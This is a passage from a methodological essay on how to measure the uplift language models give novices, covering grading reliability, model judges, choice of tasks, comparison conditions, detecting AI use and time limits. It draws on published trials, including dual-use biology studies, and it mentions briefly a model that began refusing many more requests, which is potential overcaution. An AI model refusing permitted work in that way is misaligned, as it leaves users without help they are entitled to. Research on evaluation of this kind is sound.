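The calculation compares the variance between memos with the variance within them, much as the CWS index does for one person's repeated judgments. The overall average is 3. The squared distances of the four averages from 3 add up to 4.5; multiplying by two graders and dividing by one less than the number of memos gives a variance between memos of 3. The squared distances of the eight scores from their own memo's average also add up to 3, and dividing by four memos gives a variance within memos of 0.75. For two graders,

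intraclass correlation = (between − within) ÷ (between + within) = 2.25 ÷ 3.75 = 0.60

About 60% of the variance in a single grader's scores reflects differences between memos, and the rest reflects disagreement between graders. The average of k graders' scores has a reliability of kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the intraclass correlation, here about 0.6. This gives a reliability of 0.75 for two graders and 0.82 for three.

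If memos are randomly assigned to graders, this disagreement doesn't bias the difference between the arms. It does widen the spread of scores, which multiplies the standardised effect by the square root of the scores' reliability. A true effect of 0.50 will appear as 0.39 with one grader and 0.43 with two.

An ordinary correlation doesn't detect that one grader is stricter than another. If one grader gives three memos 2, 3 and 4 and a stricter one gives them 1, 2 and 3, their scores correlate perfectly, but the intraclass correlation is only 0.60. If the stricter grader happens to mark most of the model arm, that arm's scores will be biased downward, so each grader should mark equal numbers of memos from both arms.

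High agreement doesn't make the grades valid, since both graders may be rewarding polish.

### Physicians' decisions about treatment

Goh and colleagues used a rubric because their cases had no single right answer. They give the example of a doctor who finds a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung by chance. An immediate biopsy might be best for a patient who is unlikely to return for follow-up, while repeated scans might be best for one with a short life expectancy. For each case, a group of five that included two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field agreed over several rounds on which answers deserved points. Every reasonable answer earned some points, so a score of 40% was not a failing grade.

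The trial randomly gave half of 92 physicians GPT-4 on top of their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and the other half only the usual resources. Everyone had an hour for up to five cases. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and the others 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.2. Those with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

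The graders did not deduct points for wrong answers, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians with GPT-4 may have scored higher just by writing more. Suppose a heat-plan rubric gives one point for each correct explanation, up to eight. A memo with ten explanations, five of them right, gets five points, while a memo with four explanations, all right, gets four. If graders deduct half a point for each wrong explanation, the first memo gets 2.5 and the second still gets four. The one-page limit in the invented study helps, but the organisers should also decide on a penalty before grading starts.

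The choice of rubric may determine whether a study finds uplift. An earlier trial by Goh's group gave 50 physicians cases to diagnose. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the confidence interval for the difference was −4 to 8 points. Another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, lists scoring among the possible reasons the two trials' results differed, along with differences in the tasks and in how physicians used the model.

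### Patent lawyers' drafts

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. They gave 90 of the lawyers, chosen at random, an unreleased Google writing assistant, and the other 43 worked without it. After 10 days and again after 90 days, the lawyers drafted part of a patent for an imaginary invention. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that 91 lawyers completed the full protocol.

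Park's Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), describes the grading in more detail. Two attorneys, drawn at random from six at an outside firm, graded each draft without knowing who had used AI. They gave 1 to 5 points for each of five qualities: enforceability, technical accuracy, strategic ambiguity (claims broad enough to be useful), completeness and clarity. Autor had already named these criteria in the trial's public registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), and promised a definition for every score.

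Access raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90. The two graders' scores correlated at only 0.47 to 0.59. If we treat those figures as intraclass correlations, the average of the two scores had a reliability of 0.64 to 0.74. On that assumption, the effect after ten days would have been about 0.4 standard deviations without the grading noise.

On the last task, everyone corrected a flawed draft without AI. Among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, those who had used the assistant for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher. Less experienced lawyers showed no average gain, but only 24 of them took this test, including seven in the comparison arm. So a higher grade for work done with a model is not evidence that the person has become more skilled. *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*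 (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Google paid the study's direct costs and employed six of its seven authors, so Google had an interest in the result.

The effects in these trials are a poor guide to what the model arm would gain in the invented study, because the physicians and lawyers were not novices. Novices have more room to improve, and the less experienced lawyers did gain more on the drafts. But a physician can often tell when GPT-4 suggests something foolish, and a person who has never evaluated a public programme may not be able to.

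### Law professors who preferred the models' answers

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen American professors of contract law, again not novices, compared answers without knowing who had written them. The professors first wrote questions of the kind that students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor then answered ten questions by other professors. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could draw on the course textbook.

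In 2,918 comparisons, the professors chose which of two answers they would rather give a student. The models' answers beat professors' answers 75.33% of the time on average. All sixteen professors preferred the models' answers overall, and the one who chose them least often did so in 56% of comparisons. The professors could also flag an answer as harmful to learning. On average, 12.06% of the judges who read a professor's answer flagged it, compared with 3.53% for a model's answer.

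This study tests an assumption behind similarity scores, that an expert's answer is a good target. One professor's answers had a harm rate of 39.75%. If a researcher had picked that professor to write the reference answers, novices would have scored higher for matching answers that other professors often considered harmful. The study did not measure uplift, because nobody in it used a model to do a task.

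The result may mean that experts can recognise better answers than the ones they write. This is plausible, especially since the professors were asked to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research. With an hour per question, they might have beaten the models.

Alternatively, the judges may have rewarded fluency. Length was the strongest predictor of a win among the seven text features that Salinas and colleagues measured, and an answer one standard deviation longer had nearly twice the odds of winning. The models still won more often than all seven features together predicted, which Salinas and colleagues take as a sign that content mattered. But these features come from words and syntax, so they can miss tone and flow, as the text controls in the merchandising trial could. Answers that a standard formula rated as easier to read won less often, which counts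 against a simple version of the fluency explanation.

Salinas and colleagues also argue that the judges shared a professional standard, because they agreed with one another more than a calculated minimum. That comparison is weak, since agreement can't fall below the minimum whatever the judges do. A better benchmark is the 64% agreement expected if each judge picked the model's answer at random about 76% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). The judges agreed on about 77% of pairs for policy questions, but only 65% to 68% for the other three types. Better evidence for a shared standard is that judges were more likely to choose a professor's answer over a model's if other judges had liked the professor's answer. However, that standard could include a taste for fluent prose.

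### Separating substance from fluency

An experiment with edited memos could separate the two explanations. In the invented study, an editor could polish the prose of the comparison arm's memos and make the model arm's prose rougher, without changing the arguments in either. Graders would then score the original and edited memos from both arms, with no grader seeing two versions of the same memo. The averages below are made up.

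| | Rough prose | Polished prose |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments from the comparison arm | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Arguments from the model arm | 2.6 | 3.4 |

If the comparison arm originally wrote rough memos and the model arm polished ones, the study would have reported an uplift of 1.0 point. The table shows that 0.8 of this came from polish and 0.2 from better arguments. Unlike a statistical adjustment for style, this design doesn't compare strong analysts with weak ones, because it changes the prose and leaves the arguments alone. However, it depends on the editor, who may repair an argument while polishing it.

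Researchers can also test graders by taking a fluent memo, reversing its main conclusion or inserting a misleading comparison, and leaving the rest unchanged. If the grade hardly falls, the graders are mostly scoring the quality of the prose.

The professors in the law study labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer, but judges gave an overall preference and did not mark correctness separately. If independent checkers marked the answers to those 24 questions right or wrong, researchers could also see whether judges preferred a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one.

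### Language models as judges

Expert graders are expensive, so many researchers use a language model to grade instead. They usually check it by measuring how often it agrees with experts, but that figure is hard to interpret unless they also know how often experts agree with one another.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise to compare pairs of AI-written research reports. Five people judged each of ten pairs. The model judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgments, while two experts agreed on 58%. The model also chose the same report as the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

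If experts are inconsistent, an accurate model should agree with them more often than they agree with one another. Suppose each expert independently picks the better report 70% of the time. Two experts will then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, and a judge who is always right will agree with a given expert on 70%. Under these assumptions, the model's 68% agreement with the experts is close to the maximum. With only ten pairs, however, the confidence interval ran from 54% to 80%, so the model may have done little better than chance.

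In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) also found 68% agreement, in their case between model judges and dietitians. Agreement with clinical psychologists was 64%. They recruited ten experts in each field and concluded that human experts should stay in the evaluation process. The same 68% can thus be used to support opposite conclusions, because whether it is a good result depends on how often experts agree with one another. It would be a bad result if dietitians agreed 90% of the time, but a good one if they agreed 58% of the time.

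Models can also apply a rubric too leniently. Pencharz and colleagues had a model grade instructions for genetically modifying petunias, then asked experts to recheck a small sample of those it rated feasible. The experts downgraded more than 70% of the sample. The instructions often relied on a generic version of a component that the rubric required them to name. The model also sometimes gave credit for information that was not in them. The experts rechecked only instructions that had passed, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model was too harsh.

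For an uplift study, the most harmful bias in a model judge is a preference for text written by models. Salinas and colleagues list biases of model judges towards longer answers, answers in a certain position and the output of their own model family. A bias that affects both arms equally does little harm to the comparison. But only the model arm contains much model-written text, so a preference for such text adds directly to the measured uplift. In the patent trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the work, although the lawyers' assistant ran on a related model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for part of the study. Autor and colleagues used those grades only as a secondary measure.

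Ordinary agreement checks can miss this bias. Salinas and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-4 Maverick on 754 pairs of answers and found that it matched the majority of professors about as often as the most typical professor did. But the professors usually preferred the models' answers. A judge that always chose model-written text would therefore also have matched them on most comparisons between a model and a professor. Artiles and colleagues' check can't detect the bias either, because AI wrote both reports in every pair.

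A more useful check is to compare the uplift found by human graders with the uplift found by a model judge. Suppose human graders give the model arm 3.5 and the comparison arm 3.1, while a model judge gives them 3.9 and 3.1. The model judge then finds twice as much uplift, 0.8 instead of 0.4, even if it ranks memos within each arm much as people do. The invented study has only 116 memos, including the experts'. One person can grade them all in about 19 hours, at ten minutes each, so human grades should be the main measure and a model's grades at most a supplement.

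### When grades and similarity agree or diverge

If access to the model raises both grades and similarity, as it did in the merchandising trial, the simplest explanation is that novices produced better work of a conventional kind. But fluent prose can also raise both measures, so their agreement is stronger evidence of better work if the gain remains after all the memos are rewritten in one style.

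Graders and reference experts may also share an error, such as trusting a flawed standard method. Grades and similarity to the reference experts' answers are therefore not independent evidence of accuracy, especially when both groups come from the same school of thought.

When similarity rises but grades don't, novices may have picked up the experts' vocabulary or usual points without using them well. Before concluding this, researchers should check whether the grades are reliable, because two graders who rarely agree can easily miss a real improvement.

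If grades rise while similarity to the expert memos stays flat or falls, novices may have found good answers that the experts did not give. The same pattern could appear if the rubric rewards quantity, or if polish raises grades more than it raises embedding similarity. To check, the organisers can take the ten memos that combine the highest grades with the lowest similarity and ask an expert who has seen neither score to list the sound arguments in each that are missing from the expert memos. If the expert finds almost none, the higher grades probably reflect presentation or volume.

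## Choosing the tasks and the comparison condition

Even with careful scoring, the uplift researchers find depends on which tasks they set and what the comparison group may use. A model can help a great deal with one task and not at all with another, and a large gain over novices working without tools can nearly disappear when the comparison group has a good search engine.

### Eight sets of biology tasks

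In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured uplift on eight sets of tasks. All eight had answer keys or fixed marking criteria, so they could measure accuracy directly. The 57 participants were novices in biology who worked at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest task. Participants in the model arm could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while those in the comparison arm had the internet without AI. Forty-seven participants with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks and were each randomly assigned to one arm. The other ten alternated between the two conditions from task to task, which is weaker than random assignment.

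Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to about 17%, or about 3.4 times as high. The study's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Comparison arm | Model arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of questions with several correct options | 0.05 | 0.28 | +0.23 |
| Another set of the same kind | 0.10 | 0.41 | +0.31 |
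| A programming task | 0.17 | 0.78 | +0.61 |
| A harder programming task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A long task with a key paper supplied | 0.58 | 0.53 | −0.05 |

A team that had run only one of these tasks could have reported a very large gain or none at all, depending on which task it chose. A different mix of tasks would also have changed the overall figure.

### Drawing tasks from a defined population

Researchers usually want to know about a kind of work, such as evaluating public programmes, and the tasks they set are a sample of it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only 17.1% included any randomly chosen questions and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. One test it describes reuses questions from an exam taken without calculators. The examiners picked numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score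 doesn't predict how it handles harder numbers.

The four programmes in the invented study are hand-picked, and people tend to pick famous cases. Analysts have written more about famous programmes, so a model's training data probably contains more about them, and the model may help more with them than with obscure ones. The organisers could instead list every national health programme of the past twenty years that has yearly death counts by region. If there were 80, they could sort them into four groups (weather, road safety, vaccination and malaria) and pick one programme at random from each. Four tasks are a small sample of 80 programmes, but random selection prevents anyone from choosing them with a result in mind.

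The pilot study in the UK AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* based its tasks on O*NET, an American catalogue of occupations that sorts work activities into four broad categories. For each category, the Institute picked the activity that occurs in the most occupations and worked with outside experts to design a task around it that needed no specialist knowledge. It recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned them either a model released in early 2025 or no AI tools.

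Average scores were 25% higher with the model. Quality rose by 22% on a monitoring task and 23% on a technical drafting task. On a task about explaining information to others, quality did not improve but people finished in 42% less time. On the fourth task, which required strategic proposals, the Institute found no significant gain in quality or speed.

That last task is the closest of the four to an analytic task without an answer key. The AI Security Institute suggests that models are weaker at open-ended work. That may be right, but the study may also have missed a real gain, because AI graders did most of the scoring and their agreement with human graders was lowest on this task (0.69, where 1 is perfect, against 0.82 to 0.92 on the others). The study also used only one task per activity, so its results can't separate a weakness at planning from a quirk of this exercise. The catalogue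 determined which activities the study covered, but the designers still decided what each task looked like.

The 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 also worried about realism. A study has to narrow many possible approaches down to something participants can finish. One practitioner warned that finding no uplift on one route to a goal doesn't rule out uplift on the routes the study left out.

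### Room above and below

A task is useless for measuring uplift if nearly everyone fails it or nearly everyone does as well as an expert. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which nearly everyone failed. In it, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, half with language models and the internet and half with the internet alone. The main outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks. When planning the study, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the model arm would succeed, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did, nine people in all. The data were compatible with a success rate in the model arm anywhere from a quarter of the internet arm's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

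Expert advice and pilot tests led the planners to underestimate how hard the work was. They had also expected one of the three tasks to be hard, but 55% of the internet arm completed it. Hong and colleagues recovered some information by tracking 22 intermediate steps. On 21 of them, more of the model arm than of the internet arm succeeded.

For estimates of deaths averted, the room for improvement is the difference between the comparison arm's distance from the reference answer and the experts' distance from it. In the heat-plan example, these distances were 0.60 and 0.30 log units. If the comparison arm had already been at 0.35, even an excellent model could have brought novices only about 0.05 closer to the reference answer before they reached expert level. A memo task is too hard to reveal a benefit from the model if novices in both arms make none of the experts' eight points.

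### Answers that are already in print

A model may have seen the answer to a task during training, and a good result would then show recall rather than help with analysis. *Test of Time* (2025) describes the usual check for this contamination, which is to alter the questions and see whether the model does worse. Checking the training data directly is very hard because most leading developers don't publish it.

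Models that search the web can also come across test material while they work on a task. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of this contamination: finding pages that name the test, pages that contain the question without its answer, and pages that contain the answer. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, a few human participants also found questions from two public task sets online. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one of the sets and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other.

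In the invented study, the five experts write their answers for the study itself, so no model can have trained on them. The organisers should keep these answers offline and never paste them into a chatbot. Published evaluations are a bigger risk. A participant who is given the name of the French heat plan can find the published estimate for July 2006. If the comparison group has to search for that figure while the model can supply it at once from its training data, the study measures retrieval.

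The organisers can test for recall by asking the model for its estimate without the case file. If the estimate is much the same with the file, the model may not be using the evidence. They can also double all the death counts in the file and check whether the estimate roughly doubles. Removing the country's name only partly prevents recall, because a model can often recognise a well-known case from its other details.

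Some practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed want organisations to build shared libraries of standard tasks. That would spread the cost and make studies easier to compare. But each use of a task gives more people the chance to post it online, so a library would need to keep its tasks private and replace them regularly.

### Supplying the sources or leaving people to find them

In the long biology task, both arms received the published paper on which the task was based, and the model arm's advantage disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants then had to read the paper instead of searching for literature, which left less for a model to help with.

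The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only about 15 people did the task, and apart from the paper, it also differed from the others in being longer and having six parts that built on one another. The participants' instructions also omitted a required element by mistake, so graders had to score the last part on seven criteria instead of ten. This affected both arms, so it can't easily explain why they scored alike, but it makes the scores less informative.

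To test the explanation, researchers would have to give the source to only some of the people in each arm. The distances below, in log units, are invented.

| | Comparison arm | Model arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants find their own data | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Participants receive a case file | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Both uplifts are valid. The first row is relevant to an official whose staff start each evaluation from nothing, and the second to one whose statistics office prepares the data. The invented study supplies a case file, so it measures help with interpreting evidence and leaves out most of the help with finding it.

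### Tasks where the model is weak

Researchers who only set tasks that suit a model will find that it helps. The consultants trial did the opposite and set tasks that ChatGPT would get wrong on its own. In the laboratory study, Hong and colleagues set by accident a task that suited the models badly, as the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used the models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those in the internet arm, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

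A random draw of tasks will include the model's weak spots about as often as they occur in real work. If the organisers add more of these tasks as traps, to see whether novices notice the model's mistakes, they should report them separately. Otherwise the average depends on how many traps they set. A trap can be a feature of the case file that models tend to miss, such as a table that counts deaths by week while all the others count by month. Researchers need to recheck the traps with every new model, because it may handle them easily.

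### A pilot that can reject a task

Before the study, the organisers should write down what would make them drop a task, then test each one. In the invented study, the five experts answer first. Eight novices who won't take part in the main study then do the task with the comparison arm's tools. Finally, the organisers run the recall tests and spend half an hour searching for a published answer.

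| Drop the task if | Because |
|---|---|
| The experts' average distance from one another is above 0.5 log units (a factor of about 3) | The reference answer is too uncertain |
| The pilot novices are less than 0.1 further from the reference than the experts are | There is no room for uplift |
| More than a third of them produce no estimate, or can't explain where it came from | The task is too hard |
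| The model's estimate ignores changes to the figures in the case file | The model may be recalling an answer |
| The search finds a published estimate | Participants can look it up |

If a task fails, the organisers take the next programme in that group's shuffled list. They should publish how many they rejected and why, since the results apply only to programmes that can pass.

None of the eight novices gets to use the model. If some did, the organisers would learn which tasks show a large uplift and could end up keeping only those.

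Small pilots can easily mislead. If 18.8% of people can complete a task, as the laboratory study's planners assumed, a pilot with six people will still have no successes 29% of the time. With twenty people the chance is under 2%, so twenty failures would have been a clear warning that the task was harder than assumed. One practitioner suggested to Paskov and colleagues that AI agents could act as extra pilot participants. They are cheap to run and may well expose a confusing instruction, but they can't show how hard a novice will find the work.

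### What the comparison arm gets

In the made-up example below, the model arm's average distance is 0.45 log units throughout, and only the comparison arm's tools change.

| Comparison arm's tools | Its average distance | Uplift | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case file only | 0.80 | 0.35 | What does the model add to a novice's unaided work? |
| Web search without AI summaries | 0.60 | 0.15 | What does it add to conventional search? |
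| Web search with AI summaries | 0.55 | 0.10 | What does a chatbot add to search as people now find it? |
| An older model | 0.50 | 0.05 | What does the new version add to the old one? |

All four results could be correct for the same model. A developer deciding whether to release a new version needs the last comparison, and someone asking what language models have changed overall needs one of the first two. The forecasting trial by Schoenegger and colleagues used a different comparison condition from these four, a weak chatbot that refused to forecast.

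"Web search" is now an ambiguous comparison condition because search engines also write answers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches into Google in March and April 2026. An AI-written summary appeared for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports summaries for 97% of 499 English queries. The two papers' figures differ partly because they used different queries. A novice who types "how many deaths do heat plans prevent?" is likely to get a summary, so participants given ordinary Google for comparison are using a language model some of the time.

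Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries on participants' devices and on the network. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, comparison participants switched to Google's "Web" tab, which hides the summaries. This method works only if participants remember to switch.

Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that comparison conditions vary widely between studies, and some proposed standard sets of tools for common settings. One described a "boiling frog" problem that arises when the comparison condition is updated as the technology improves. If each of five successive models cuts the distance by 0.05 relative to the one before, every study will show a small uplift, but the five models together will have cut the distance by 0.25, which makes the typical error 1.8 times smaller.

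For the invented study, the best comparison condition is web search, with AI summaries blocked in both arms. The arms then differ only in whether participants have the chatbot, and researchers can repeat the comparison in later years. The setup is less realistic, though, because fewer and fewer people search without AI summaries.

Forbidding AI also affects who takes part. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked experienced programmers to submit tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to join. The estimated time saving was 18% for programmers from an earlier study and 4% for new recruits, and neither differed clearly from zero. METR believes the true savings are probably larger, because the missing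 people and tasks are the ones AI helps most. Giving everyone the same tasks, as the invented study does, prevents participants from holding tasks back, but the organisers still need to record who refuses to take part or leaves after learning which arm they are in.

### Catching AI use in the comparison arm

If 3 of the 12 people in the comparison arm secretly use a model and benefit as much as the people in the model arm, the measured uplift will be about 0.11 instead of the true 0.15, a quarter lower.

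Asking people whether they used AI is easy but unreliable. In the laboratory study, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted to occasional AI use. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, compared what people admitted with what they did in an online survey. They flagged anyone who copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something into every open question. On Prolific, they flagged 8% of 50 people, none of whom admitted using AI. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 83.7% of 49 people either met the pasting criteria or admitted using AI. These cases are suspected, not proven, but the gap between the platforms is large.

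On Prolific, the share of participants flagged for AI use fell from 8% to zero when they were asked to agree not to use it, but with 50 people in each group, the difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI when copy and paste was blocked, and many of the other answers were useless. Suspected AI users tended to take longer than everyone else, so a fast response was not a sign of AI use.

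These signs would catch less in an uplift study. Retyping a chatbot's answer leaves no trace of pasting, and although it saves no time in a five-minute survey, it is well worth the effort in a 90-minute evaluation. A lack of the usual keyboard signals is a clue that an AI agent is operating the web browser, since one that Xu and Malkin tested filled in the form without producing any.

In an uplift study, removing comparison-arm memos because they read too smoothly would be a serious mistake. It also removes the best human writers, which makes the model look more helpful than it is. Many researchers do judge by style. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who collect written answers online. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 63.6% relied on an AI-like writing style and only 11.4% used automated detectors.

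Keeping the comparison group from using AI is easier with 24 people than with a thousand. They can work in a supervised room on the study's laptops, with chatbots blocked and phones left outside. The two arms should come on different days so that they don't trade tips. At the end, the organisers can let people admit to using AI without losing their pay, as some of Paskov's practitioners proposed. Paying by the hour, with no bonus for good answers, also removes a reason to cheat, though it may make people try less hard.

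The practitioners also suggested removing people who break the rules. The main analysis should still include everyone, since those who cheat may be the ones who found the task hardest, but researchers can repeat it without them as a check. Hong and colleagues did this, and their conclusions did not change.

### When the model changes during the study

Unlike a drug, a chatbot can change during a trial, because its developer can alter it overnight without telling anyone. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse many more requests while keeping the same name, and that the earlier version was no longer available. A developer may also keep the same model but change its hidden instructions, safety filters or tools.

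Researchers sometimes change the available models during a study on purpose. In the laboratory study, participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as each was released, both in the last weeks. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study, but only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. If everyone in the model arm gets the new version on the same day, the comparison between arms is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some people finish before the change and others start after it, the model arm's average mixes two treatments.

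Small studies can mostly avoid the problem by finishing quickly. The organisers of the invented study should use a dated version of the model, which some developers offer to programmers, and run the sessions within two weeks. They can also send the model the same ten questions every morning and save the answers. A sudden rise in refusals or a shift in its estimates would show that something had changed. They should spread each arm's sessions evenly over the two weeks, so that a change in the search engine or the news doesn't affect one arm more than the other.

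### Skill with AI

A novice in programme evaluation may be an expert at using chatbots. One of Paskov's practitioners expects someone who has never used a chatbot to gain little from it at first, but to do much better after six months of practice. If so, uplift depends on how much chatbot experience the recruits have, and it will rise over the years as people gain practice, even if the model stays the same.

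The laboratory study offers little support for this. Prior experience with language models did not clearly change the models' effect on the one task that Hong and colleagues could analyse, and people who used the models more did not do better. But everyone had received four hours of training before random assignment, which may have narrowed the differences between them. Even after this training, 40% of the participants given the models never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work.

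Training only the model arm would mix the effect of the lesson with the effect of the model. Hong and colleagues avoided this by training everyone before assigning the arms. The invented study could do the same with a half-hour lesson on examples unrelated to public health, followed by a short practical test of skill with AI. The organisers would then split the 24 novices into a more skilled and a less skilled half and randomly assign six people from each half to each arm. With so few people, unrestricted random assignment could easily put eight of the twelve more skilled users in one arm.

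The organisers should publish the test scores along with the results. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and most recruited through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. People who volunteer for a study of AI probably use it more than most people do, so readers need to know how skilled the participants were before applying the result to an ordinary office.

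## How time limits change the answer

The invented study gives each novice 90 minutes per programme. A different limit could change the measured uplift as much as different tools would, and limits in published studies vary widely. The merchandising trial took one session of about 45 minutes, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for their longest biology task, and the laboratory study lasted eight weeks. Readers often can't find out how long participants had. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, make it hard to tell whether participants in an uplift study had a day or a week.

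Researchers can measure the quality of people's work after a fixed time, the time people take to reach a fixed quality, or the quality of the work when people choose to stop. In a review of ways to measure the ability of AI agents, METR (2026) describes the first two as score at fixed expenditure and expenditure at fixed score, where expenditure can mean time or money. The result can depend on which measure researchers use. On the explanation task in the AI Security Institute's pilot study, the model did not improve quality but cut working time by 42%.

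### Two learning curves

Suppose the novices' average distance from the experts' answer on the heat plan, in log10 units, shrinks as they work:

distance after t minutes = 0.40 + 0.80 × (1/2)^(t/h)

Everyone starts with a guess that is 1.20 away, a factor of 16, and never gets closer than 0.40, however long they work. The distance beyond 0.40, which is 0.80 at the start, halves every 45 minutes without the model and every 22.5 minutes with it. The table gives the results under three time limits, with uplift calculated before rounding.

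| Time limit | Comparison arm | Model arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 90 minutes | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 4 hours | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

A team that allowed half an hour would report a large uplift, while one that allowed four hours would report none, because 24 participants are far too few to detect a difference of 0.02. Both would be right, but the first result matters to an official who needs a figure before a press conference, and the second to one whose staff have the whole afternoon.

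The time needed to reach a fixed quality is a steadier measure here. Novices get within 0.60 of the experts after 90 minutes without the model and after 45 minutes with it. Any other target between 1.20 and 0.40 also takes half as long with the model, so the speed-up stays at 2 even as the uplift in quality shrinks to almost nothing. METR notes that such a ratio is the same for every target only when one curve is the other stretched along the time axis.

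Real curves may cross. Suppose instead that novices with the model adopt its first estimate and rarely question it. Their average distance falls quickly to 0.51 after 90 minutes, then never drops below 0.50. They are still ahead of the comparison arm then, but it overtakes them after about two and a quarter hours and reaches 0.42 after four. A speed-up can't be calculated for a target of 0.45, because the model arm never reaches it. METR uses the term "tortoise-hare" for a similar pattern between AI agents and people working separately, in which the agents do better on small budgets and the people do better on large ones.

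### When people stop by choice

Outside an experiment, people usually decide for themselves when their work is good enough. If novices in the first pair of curves work for two hours without the model but are satisfied after 45 minutes with it, the comparison arm finishes at 0.53 and the model arm at 0.60. Access has then made the answers worse, even though novices with the model do better when both groups work for the same amount of time. It has also saved each of them 75 minutes. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy the official would give up to save an hour of staff time. METR describes measures that combine score and cost once someone has decided how to weigh one against the other.

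There is some evidence that AI help affects how long people persist. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to AI after about ten minutes of help performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers.

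Those people gave up after the help had gone, so the result doesn't show that people stop too early while they still have a model. But it is a reason not to have each novice in the invented study do two programmes with the model and then two without it. Using the model first might make novices do worse on the second pair, which would make the uplift look too large.

### Who gains from a short limit

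A chatbot can write a complete memo in a minute or two, while a novice without one may spend the first half hour reading the case file. Under a 30-minute limit, many novices in the comparison arm will hand in notes instead of a memo, and the difference between the arms will mostly reflect who finished. That difference is real uplift for someone who needs any memo in half an hour, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the analysis.

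Missing answers can also bias the results. If five of the twelve novices in the comparison arm have no estimate after 30 minutes and the researchers leave them out, the seven who remain are probably the fastest and most able, so the arm looks better than it was. The form should therefore require everyone to enter a best guess, however rough, before it closes.

A short limit can also put the model arm at a disadvantage. Someone new to chatbots has to work out what to ask and how to give the model the case file. A careful novice who receives an estimate of 4,000 then has to trace its source, which may take another twenty minutes. If time runs out first, the novice has to hand in either the unchecked number or their own rough one. A tight limit therefore favors novices who copy the number without checking it. The half-hour lesson that everyone receives before random assignment reduces the time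 needed to learn the tool, but not the time needed to check its answers.

The experts need the same time limit as the novices because their performance depends on time too. With 90 minutes, the experts' answers are 0.30 apart on average. Suppose that with 30 minutes they would be 0.50 apart. The comparison arm's distance of 0.90 is then 0.40 above the expert level, and the model closes almost half of that gap. If a researcher compared the novices' 30-minute answers with the experts' 90-minute answers instead, the gap would be 0.60, and the model would seem to close less than a third of it.

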